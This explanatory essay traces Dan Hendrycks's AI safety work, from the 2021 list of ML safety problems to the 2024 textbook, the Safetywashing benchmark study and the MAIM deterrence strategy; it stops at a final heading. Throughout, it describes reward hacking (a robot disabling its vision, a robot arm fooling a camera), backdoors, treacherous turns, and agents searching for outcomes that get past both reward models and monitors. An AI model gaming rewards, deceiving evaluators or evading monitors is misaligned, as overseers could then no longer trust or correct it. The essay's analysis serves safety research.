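# Dan Hendrycks on AI risk: from a list of machine learning safety problems to a national security strategy

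## What did "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" count as a safety problem?

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit he founded with Oliver Zhang in 2022. Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behavior from data instead of following hand-written rules. Hendrycks became known for technical work, including MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge. His later work moved toward policy, from a research agenda in 2021 to a textbook in 2024 and a strategy for governments in 2025.

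The agenda dates from Hendrycks's doctoral years at Berkeley. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) named four problems they considered ready for research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They defined ML safety as ML research that makes the adoption of ML more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and rare ones. This definition covers both deliberate harm, such as a hacker's attack, and accidental harm, such as an engineer's oversight, which engineers usually treat separately.

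### Safety, security and the 2016 list

Safety usually means guarding against unintended harm, and security means guarding against deliberate attack. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes the number, and a mismatch reveals the damage. The checksum doesn't help against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum for the altered text. To guard against her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Noise and Eve may do identical damage, but they call for different tools because Eve adapts to the defense.

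An AI system can be safe without being secure, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that is safe in normal traffic but can be hacked remotely, and a medical system that keeps its data secure but gives biased advice.

The best-known earlier list of problems stayed on the safety side of this line. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges from poor design. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain five of them:

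- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw out stray candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it cannot ask a human about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
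- **Distributional shift:** habits that worked in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" supported work on security, meaning what a malicious adversary can do to an ML system, but considered it a related topic and did not cover it.

Hendrycks and colleagues presented their 2021 paper as a revised and expanded version of the 2016 list, written with five years of hindsight. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) briefly compares the two lists, describing the 2016 problems as mostly about alignment and robustness and the later list as wider in scope because it adds monitoring and systemic effects. The later list also makes attackers a main concern of the field, whereas the 2016 list gave them little attention.

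### The four problems

Hendrycks and colleagues thought the work was urgent. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense finding that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also doubted that market pressure would produce safe systems, and pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

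**Robustness** is a system's ability to keep working under rare events and deliberate attack. Each rare event is improbable, but there are so many kinds that a system will keep meeting them. Statisticians call this a long tail. Stop signs, for example, are harder to recognize when they are tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer. More data had not solved this by 2021, since models trained on petabytes of driving data still failed on unusual roads. A deliberate attack might target a neural network that screens for malware. If the malware's author can change the program until the network passes it, the network has failed, even if it works well on ordinary files.

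**Monitoring** covers the tools that let human operators notice trouble, and has five parts. Anomaly detectors should warn when an input or behavior is unlike anything seen before, with few enough false alarms that operators don't ignore them. In 2021, detectors for large images could not reliably flag even random noise. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches results, so that it rains on 70% of the occasions when the model gives a 70% chance of rain. Honesty was a problem because language models gave fluent but invented explanations of their answers, and gave different ones when asked again. Backdoors are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. A face recognition system at a door might work correctly for years and then admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewelry. Emergent capabilities are skills that appear as models grow, without anyone aiming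 for them, such as the arithmetic that larger versions of the language model GPT-3 became able to do.

**Alignment** means giving a system objectives that match human values and getting it to pursue them safely. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" divides the technical side into four difficulties. First, objectives are hard to specify. A company can count clicks and watch time, but wellbeing is hard to measure. Second, objectives are hard to optimize. Short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict, so a system would have to optimize over long periods, which slows down every test of whether it works. Third, objectives are brittle. A designer who cannot measure the real goal substitutes a proxy, and an optimizer may score well on the proxy while failing the goal, which is called proxy gaming. In one boat-racing video game, an AI player found it could get a high score by going the wrong way,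 catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. Fourth, objectives have unwanted side effects. Some platforms maximized clicks as a proxy for enjoyment and ended up with addicted users.

**Systemic safety** concerns the setting in which people use a model, and it covers cybersecurity and institutional decision-making. Cybersecurity matters because an attacker can seize a well-behaved ML system through a flaw in the ordinary software around it, and because ML might itself make hacking easier. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" recommended research with clearly defensive uses, such as detecting intruders and patching insecure code. On decision-making, the paper noted that nuclear weapons were a dependable technology, but misunderstanding and political turmoil still led to several close calls during the Cold War. It proposed ML tools that forecast events and raise considerations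 a leader might miss, and it called this part speculative.

In the first version, of September 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called the fourth area "external safety" and described it as reducing risks to how ML systems are handled. In the later version they renamed it "systemic safety" and described it as "reducing deployment hazards", but barely changed its contents. They also made a smaller revision that may matter more. The first version gave self-preservation as an example of an unintended goal that might emerge in a system, and the later one added power-seeking.

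### Why attacks are on the list

An obvious reason to study attacks is that attackers exist. Hendrycks and colleagues gave another reason, which is the paper's most important argument on whether safety and security are one field.

Since nobody can write human values down as a formula, a designer may train a neural network on examples of human judgment and use its scores as a reward. A second system, the agent, then learns to act in ways that maximize the score. But the scoring network makes mistakes. If V(x) is the true value of an outcome x and R(x) is the network's score, the error is e(x) = R(x) − V(x). The agent looks for the outcome with the largest R(x), which equals V(x) + e(x). An outcome can score highest because it is good or because the network overrates it, and the agent gets the same reward in both cases.

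High average accuracy gives little protection here. Suppose the network scores 99.9% of plans correctly and badly overrates the remaining 0.1%. Someone who picks a plan at random will get an overrated one about once in a thousand tries. An agent that compares a million plans will find about a thousand overrated ones, and if any of those scores higher than the best accurately scored plan, the agent will choose an overrated plan. The more plans the agent compares, the more its choice depends on the network's worst errors rather than its typical performance.

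An attacker on an image classifier solves nearly the same problem. In the standard version the attacker takes an image x with correct label y and looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier f as wrong as possible:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L measures the error and ε caps the size of the change. Both searches run over a trained network's inputs and end at one where the output is badly wrong in the searcher's favor. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore concluded that a learned reward function needs adversarial robustness, and that developers should test it regularly for loopholes. Their argument involves no human attacker. The checksum was useless to Alice and Bob because Eve adapted to it, and an agent in training also adapts to the defense.

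In *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a preview of the paper, Hendrycks (2021) warned that learning a proxy for human values is not enough, because the proxy must also withstand optimizers with an incentive to game it. A plain-language summary, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2023), lists making reward models more robust as an alignment task rather than a robustness task.

The idea predates 2021. Amodei and colleagues had already described the relation between an ML system and its reward function as adversarial, and had noted that learned rewards inherit the weaknesses of neural networks. But they listed adversarial robustness as only one of ten possible remedies for reward hacking, and cautioned that it could address only some cases. An agent can tamper with the sensor that counts its score without fooling a neural network. The boat in the racing game exploited a flaw in the points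 system, which a more robust network would not have fixed. The argument therefore shows that alignment by learned rewards needs adversarial robustness, but not how much of alignment that covers.

The analogy is also weak on intent. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues stretched the notion of an adversary to "a person, system, or force that aims to attack, subvert, or deceive", but the boat was maximizing points. This difference matters for the choice of defenses, though not for the mathematics of the search. A state can deter or prosecute a hacker, but it cannot deter an optimization procedure. Developers, however, can halt and retrain their own agent, which they cannot do with an outsider.

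A more practical doubt is that most research at the time studied attacks that used the formula above with a very small ε, so that a human could hardly see the change to the image. An agent that games a reward has no reason to stay close to an ordinary input. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) addresses this by calling for work on visible attacks and on attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance. A year later Hendrycks co-wrote a forum post, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, which collects criticisms of each research area. For adversarial robustness, these include that most of the field ignores large and unforeseen attacks, that little knowledge seems to carry over from images to text, and that the available defenses reduce accuracy considerably. The post also defends the focus on images on the grounds that image attacks are the strongest known and so give the best preview of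 what a powerful optimizer could do.

That answer seems reasonable as a guess about where to learn, but it does not show that defenses against tiny image changes would also protect reward models. Researchers also had other motives for the image work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives three common reasons to measure robustness. One is to defend against a real attacker, and another is to measure progress by the gap between humans and machines on adversarial inputs.

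The 2022 post goes further, claiming that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimize. This is true only if "fully robust" means correct on every input an optimizer could reach. A network can resist all manipulation and still represent the wrong values, which leaves the problem of specifying the right ones.

### Four layers with holes

Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect any one of the four areas to be enough. They compared the areas to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard with holes, and a hazard does harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice.

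How much protection extra layers add depends on whether they miss the same hazards. Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of hazards. If the misses are independent, the share that gets through all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If every layer misses the same hazards, 10% get through, the same as with one layer. If 1% of hazards defeat all four layers for some shared reason and the remaining misses are independent, each layer still misses 10%, but slightly over 1% of hazards get through all four, about a hundred times more than under full independence.

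"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls this picture highly simplified, but its appendix gives a reason to hope that the layers differ. It treats risk as the product of how prevalent a hazard is, exposure to it, and the damage it does. The example is a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor removes the hazard from the surroundings, which corresponds to systemic safety. A warning sign reduces exposure, as monitoring does. A fall harms a young adult less than an elderly person, which corresponds to robustness. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous. Safeguards that act on different factors have some chance of failing for different reasons.

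But the argument about reward functions gives reason to doubt that the layers are independent. A learned reward and an anomaly detector may both be neural networks with similar blind spots. Amodei and colleagues had raised the same worry in 2016 about combining several reward functions, since some bad behaviors may affect all of them. And an agent that gains from getting past both the reward model and the monitor will search for outcomes that pass both, and will tend to find them even if they are rare. Multiplying the four percentages therefore suits hazards that behave like noise, but the resulting 0.01% is far too optimistic for hazards that behave like Eve. The true figure for those depends on how hard the search is and how different the layers are.

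### What the authors left out, and what came after

The 2021 paper mentions catastrophes but says little about human extinction. According to the 2022 post that Hendrycks co-wrote, this was deliberate, because much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses its potential. The post covers many of the same problems and gives existential risk as the reason to work on them.

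Some of the motives look quite different as a result. In 2021 the leading example of a backdoor was the face recognition system at the door. In 2022 backdoor research was practice for detecting a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until humans can no longer correct its course. The 2022 case for cybersecurity added that a hacker could turn an aligned system into a misaligned one, and that the theft and spread of advanced models might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. Someone who read only the 2021 paper could fairly take the four problems for a broad program of engineering reliability, since the individual arguments do not depend on a risk of extinction. But that reading misses why the authors ranked the problems as they did.

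The boundaries between the areas also changed. Honesty moved from monitoring to alignment, and systemic safety gained research on cooperation among AIs. Proxy gaming, one of the alignment problems in 2021, moved from the main list to a section on possible additional areas. The 2022 post described it as "not clearly an area in its own right" and as resembling adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the detection of emergent behavior, applied to systems that make sequences of decisions. This took the 2021 argument to its conclusion by treating a central alignment problem largely as a matter of building defenses and detectors.

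If so, much depends on whether the defenses and detectors improve. In the post's 2022 ratings, adversarial robustness received the top mark for importance and the lowest for neglect, since many people already worked on it. Yet no model matched human robustness even on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. Progress on detecting anomalous images was slower, perhaps because fewer researchers were working on it.

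Robustness has not caught up since. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025, published in conference proceedings in 2026) finds that progress has been slow even on toy problems such as small changes to images, and that weak evaluations have often held it back. It argues that the problems for large language models (LLMs) are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A wrong label is a clear failure for an image classifier, which has one task, but a general-purpose model has no single task for a defender to secure. The same difficulty applies to the learned reward functions in the 2021 argument, because a developer who cannot define failure precisely for a system with open-ended tasks will also struggle to show that the network scoring its behavior is robust.

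## What did the 2024 textbook add to the list?

The 2021 agenda listed problems for machine learning researchers to work on. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) is a 603-page textbook for a much wider readership of students and practitioners, and it assumes no background in AI or philosophy. It aims to collect scattered knowledge about AI risk, make the main ideas more precise and replace unspoken assumptions with established models from fields such as engineering, economics and biology. Hendrycks also built a course around the book.

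The book has three parts. "AI and Societal-Scale Risks" surveys possible catastrophes and explains how modern AI works. "Safety" covers individual AI systems, safety engineering and complex systems. "Ethics and Society" covers the values an AI should serve, conflict and cooperation between competing parties, and governance. Hendrycks leaves out many present harms, such as privacy breaches and environmental damage, because others already cover them well. Existential risk, which the 2021 paper had largely avoided, appears in the first few pages.

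### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, had already sorted the dangers by cause, and much of the textbook's opening chapter repeats their text word for word. They named four sources:

- **Malicious use** is the intentional cause. In 2022 researchers took an AI that designed non-toxic drugs and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX.
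- **An AI race** is the structural cause. In one fictional scenario, rival militaries let AIs retaliate automatically because humans react too slowly. One system detects an attack that isn't happening and strikes, the other side's system strikes back, and the war is over before anyone knows how it started.
- **Organizational risks** are the accidental cause. During a code cleanup, OpenAI researchers flipped the sign of a reward by mistake. A model that they wanted to write uplifting text produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight.
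- **Rogue AIs** are the internal cause. Researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged it through a camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. The fear is that a much more capable system could mislead its evaluators about its goals.

The list includes both attackers and accidents, and the textbook's definitions also group them together. Hendrycks calls any source of danger a hazard, and a hazard with malicious intent a threat, which makes security a branch of safety. The remedies still differ a good deal. For malicious use, the 2023 paper recommends better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. For a race, it recommends regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, and for organizational failures, audits and information security.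 It relies mainly on technical research only for rogue AIs.

The best argument for keeping the four risks together is that one can lead to another. Hendrycks gives the example of a company in an AI race that cuts spending on information security. Its model leaks, and someone uses it to do harm. Better alignment research would not have prevented this. He concludes that people worried about existential risk have focused too narrowly on technical control of AI and should also support broader measures.

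### Where the four problems of 2021 went

Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety made up the whole 2021 agenda. In the textbook they share one chapter out of eight, on making a single AI system safe. Several topics moved between them:

| Topic | Place in 2021 | Place in the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Backdoors | Monitoring | Robustness, as "Trojan attacks" |
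| Honesty | Monitoring | Alignment, as deception |
| Proxy gaming | Alignment | Robustness |
| Power-seeking | A single example of an unintended goal | A main topic of alignment |
| Cybersecurity and decision-making | Systemic safety | Systemic safety, with pandemics and misinformation added |

The textbook's most telling change is to move proxy gaming beside adversarial examples, the inputs that attackers craft to fool a network. Hendrycks discusses them together because both exploit the gap between a measurable proxy and the real goal. This follows from the 2021 argument about learned rewards, but some of his own examples fit it better than others. YouTube once ranked videos by watch time, and creators responded with misleading titles and increasingly extreme content. As in the boat race, the flaw was in the chosen goal, not in the network. The robot arm is a better fit because a second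 camera angle would have exposed the trick.

The chapter also covers machine unlearning, a newer technique meant to reduce the risks from both attackers and rogue AIs. Developers try to remove particular knowledge, such as parts of virology, from a trained model so that it is less useful to someone making a bioweapon. Hendrycks suggests, more speculatively, that removing a deceptive system's knowledge of its surroundings could also make it less dangerous. Unlearning is much less useful if the model can relearn what was removed with a little extra training.

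### Counting failures and weighing them

The 2021 appendix had treated risk as a product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In the textbook Hendrycks splits the hazard into its probability and its severity, and adds up the result for every hazardous event h:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

The equation is useful mainly for finding ways to reduce risk. Even when people can't make a virus less severe, masks reduce exposure to it and vaccines reduce vulnerability. In an extended version, Hendrycks divides by the ability to cope, meaning the ability to recover afterwards. Nobody can recover from extinction, so that ability is zero and the risk becomes infinite.

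He also objects to talk of "solving the alignment problem", since real risks never reach zero. He would prefer a target such as a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century. But the extended equation can't justify that target. An infinite harm multiplied by 0.01% is still infinite, so someone has to decide separately what probability is tolerable.

For the probability itself, engineers count "nines" of reliability. If p is the share of uses in which a system works correctly, the number of nines is

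k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that is 99% reliable has two nines, and one that is 99.99% reliable has four. Over a million uses, the first fails about 10,000 times and the second about 100 times. Each extra nine cuts failures by a factor of ten, although the percentage barely changes. If a failure would end civilization, an extra nine makes civilization's expected lifespan ten times longer.

As Hendrycks points out, nines measure how often a system fails, not how much damage it does. A hundred failures could be a hundred lost board games, or ninety-nine lost games and a pandemic. Average damage is also an unreliable measure when rare events cause most of the harm. Suppose a thousand failures each do 4 units of damage. One more failure that does 10,000 units raises the average to about 14, though the typical failure still does 4. An average computed before that event would have badly underestimated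 the danger.

A clean safety record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe at each use still has about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand uses without one. Hendrycks compares people who trust such records to a turkey that trusts its keepers because they have fed it for months.

Attackers cause a further problem, because a system's failure rate depends on who is using it. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had a large advantage over human players until researchers discovered a flaw. Amateurs who knew about the flaw could then beat it consistently. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents would have earned it several nines of reliability, but that record did not predict how it would perform against someone who knew the flaw.

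### Why cautious parties may still race

A developer might understand all of this and still cut corners because a rival might do the same. Hendrycks calls this a collective action problem, in which each party makes a choice that is reasonable for itself, but the results are bad for everyone. Suppose developers A and B each choose between caution and racing. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher is better.

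| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

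Here the textbook shifts from analyzing the model to analyzing the companies or states competing to build it. A perfectly well-behaved model would not end the race, and might even encourage it by making racing less dangerous.

In Hendrycks's military version, leaders might think that automating their weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AIs, and that not automating them carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If they consider defeat as bad as extinction, they will automate. But if both sides reason this way and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and one of them may still lose the war.

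It is harder to tell whether a real race has the payoffs in the table. In the fictional war above, the officers would prefer that every country automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. Trust would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country does better by racing even if its rival is certain to be cautious. The officers' situation looks more like the table with each 4 replaced by a 2, perhaps because racing alone is also dangerous. Each country then does best by matching its rival. Inspections that prove each side's restraint could end that kind of race, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties. Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about which game the countries are in, and nobody has measured the payoffs.

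Both versions of the table also treat the rival's choice as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches humans across most tasks), disputes this, arguing that one side's actions affect how likely the other is to race. It also questions whether the race is winner-takes-all, since several catastrophic risks would remain after someone built an aligned system.

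In the textbook, Hendrycks puts his hopes in cooperation, though he proposed a form of deterrence a year later. He quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who warned that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

### A test for safety research

Competition also affects which research gets called safety. Companies often train chatbots by having people compare the chatbots' answers, which makes the chatbots less toxic. But people also prefer clever answers, so the same training makes the models more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Hendrycks therefore says that safety research should improve safety relative to general capabilities, such as reasoning and planning, and that researchers should measure both. He calls it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety.

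Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks, applied the idea in *Safetywashing* to the benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety. They ran 26 chat models through 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the single score that best captured the differences between models. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and they treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

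| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AIs) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
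| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −66.8% |

A developer could raise its scores on the first four simply by training a bigger model, but more capable models did worse on the last two. Scores for knowing what is ethical improved with capability, but scores for behaving well did not. Ren and colleagues warn against trusting even this distinction without measuring each new benchmark.

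The results for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, depended heavily on the metric. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with the accuracy of chat models, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score can still be fair for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but it is misleading for ranking different models because it then mostly reflects accuracy.

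These figures describe models from 2024, such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and the correlations may differ for current ones. A property can matter for safety and still improve as models get more capable. A high correlation may mean that the property will improve without special effort, or that the benchmark misses the cases where special effort is needed, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't by itself make a benchmark good.

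The test also favors adversarial robustness for images, Trojan detection, anomaly detection and transparency, which Hendrycks names as areas that have made progress without raising general capabilities. His intuition rests on an analogy with people, whose resistance to toxins doesn't improve their grades. Two of the four areas are defenses against deliberate attack, and anomaly detection is a standard way to catch intruders. Training models to give answers people prefer, which much of the industry calls alignment, does poorly on the test. Researchers who apply the test will tend to choose problems that a security engineer would recognize.

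## Would the threat of sabotage between states reduce AI risk?

In the textbook, Hendrycks hoped that rivals would cooperate. "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper for governments that he published with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, relies much more on threats. The three argue that any state racing to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task) should expect rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation could stop states from racing.

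Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. In March 2025 Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. He is now chief AI officer at Meta, and Meta Superintelligence Labs grew out of a phone call between him and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Witman (2026) in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. One of the strategy's three authors therefore helps lead the kind of project that states would watch under the strategy. Wang still considers such projects dangerous, and he warned in November 2026 that humanity may lose control, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*.

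### The plan and the alternatives

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject three other strategies. Under a hands-off approach to AI companies, dangerous models would eventually reach terrorists. A voluntary moratorium would halt development once AIs showed hazardous abilities, but a state that halted could not be sure that its rivals had. A monopoly strategy would have the US race to superintelligence in a crash program like the Manhattan Project and then dominate everyone else. They think rivals would see such a program coming and would not tolerate it.

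Their own strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Competitiveness includes making advanced chips in the US, because the country depends on factories in Taiwan that a Chinese attack could shut down. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, partly through safeguards on the models, which the paper calls AI security.

Compute security, another part of nonproliferation, treats advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Governments would license sales, track where the chips are and punish smuggling. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working outside an approved location. Information security protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model, and nobody can recall a leaked copy.

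*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends information security that stops terrorists and criminals, but not secrecy that could withstand a superpower. A project that rivals can't see into looks like a secret bid for dominance, and a rival that can't spy on it or quietly disrupt it may choose a more violent response. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This advice is odd coming from a field that had spent years trying to make AI systems harder to attack.

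### Why states would sabotage each other

The case for deterrence runs in four steps:

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival controls it.
2. Large AI projects are hard to protect.
3. States will therefore disable a rival's project before it succeeds.
4. Every state expects this, so none makes the attempt.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

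A state that controlled a superintelligence might gain a strategic monopoly, or complete dominance over its rivals, for instance by developing weapons that cancel out their nuclear arsenals. If it lost control of the superintelligence, it would endanger everybody, including its allies. According to the paper, the most plausible route to either outcome is an intelligence recursion, in which AI research and development is fully autonomous and AIs design the next generation of AIs.

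Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that any country would get far enough ahead. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the US and point out that it could steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would turn a small lead into a large one. If the leader is six months ahead when automation makes its research ten times faster, it will have done the equivalent of five years' work by the time the rival reaches the same point.

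That is a reasonable answer about research, but even after five years of research, weapons would still have to be built and deployed. Mazarr, an analyst at the policy research organization RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that many advantages would take years to arrive, since someone has to validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. He also expects superintelligence to come unevenly, in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will.

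Hendrycks and Khoja have good evidence that states could get the access they need to sabotage rival AI projects. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so big and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

It is less clear that an attacker could stop a project for good. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis notes that developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises Abecassis had watched, players acting as the US and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, but the attacks only slowed development and never halted it. A few war games are weak evidence,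 but Mazarr is just as skeptical and writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

### Keeping the standoff stable

The paper arranges the forms sabotage could take as an escalation ladder, with spying and covert interference on the lower rungs, followed by open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. A state that starts on a lower rung gives its rival a chance to back down.

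"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes several ways to keep a dispute from escalating to the most extreme measures. States would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate. They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer civilians. They would also agree on inspections, perhaps by AI inspectors that reveal little else about a site, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs a consumer chatbot. Eventually, the authors hope for a slow recursion supervised by several states, which would accept very little risk and share the benefits.

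The paper presents MAIM as the situation that AI powers already face. The op-ed version in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, more cautiously expects it to "become the default regime". Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs prediction and recommendation. An unsigned comment under their article, apparently from someone who worked on the paper, concedes that the distinction could have been clearer. The commenter thinks that large AI projects are vulnerable now and that states should work to keep them so.

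### Where is the red line?

AI development has no single, visible event that would be an obvious trigger for retaliation, as a missile launch is in a nuclear standoff. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds in its essay that a model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, so a state could approach the point that would provoke an attack without intending to.

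Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the paper does name a red line, the intelligence recursion. They also say that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the US power grid.

This shows that a vague threat can work. But while a government knows when its own power grid fails, it has no comparable signal when AIs take over another tenth of the research at a foreign company.

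Full automation may also be too late a place for the line. Let s be the share of research work that AIs do. If they finish their share almost instantly and people work no faster than before, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − s)

| Share automated | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

These are upper limits, since experiments also take computing time. A project that automates 90% of its work is not fully autonomous, but its research could run ten times faster, which was enough in the earlier example to turn a six-month lead into five years. A state could keep a few people in charge of slow steps and stay on the permitted side of the line while gaining much of the advantage the line is meant to prevent.

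A recent proof illustrates the same difficulty. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. Lichtenberg reports that Wang called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. If the same person and model had been designing a new AI, the work would still have counted as AI-assisted research, not as a recursion. The proposed red line depends on how much people are involved in the research, so an AI can become extremely capable before the line is crossed.

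### Would a rival notice in time?

Even a well-placed line is useful only if other states can tell when someone crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, at a much lower cost than comparable American models, senior US officials said they were surprised. Arnold adds that research happens at many sites, that states will spread false information about it, and that a spy who can monitor a project can often steal from it too.

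A state might overlook a real bid for dominance, or it might attack a harmless project. The second mistake could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that 5 of 100 large AI projects are secret recursions, and that spies flag 90% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the others. On average, they would flag 4.5 real recursions and 9.5 ordinary projects, so about two-thirds of the flagged projects would be harmless.

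Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but consider it a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections to reduce it. Their account of where the danger comes from is fair, but MAIM makes mistaken suspicions more dangerous by telling states to act on them, so the inspections would have to come early. Abecassis finds this plan circular. According to the paper, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

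A related worry, raised by Abecassis, is that a recursion might finish before a rival could identify it and respond. Arnold suggests that a takeoff might happen within days or even minutes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If those projections are wrong, they say, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier red lines.

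This last concession brings them closer to Abecassis, who wants to draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Those are easier to monitor, but restricting them would also delay useful AI. MAIM still depends on AI developing at a moderate pace. In a December 2025 review, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney points out that a very fast takeoff could catch China unprepared, while a very slow one might never give the US a decisive lead.

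### Is it anything like nuclear deterrence?

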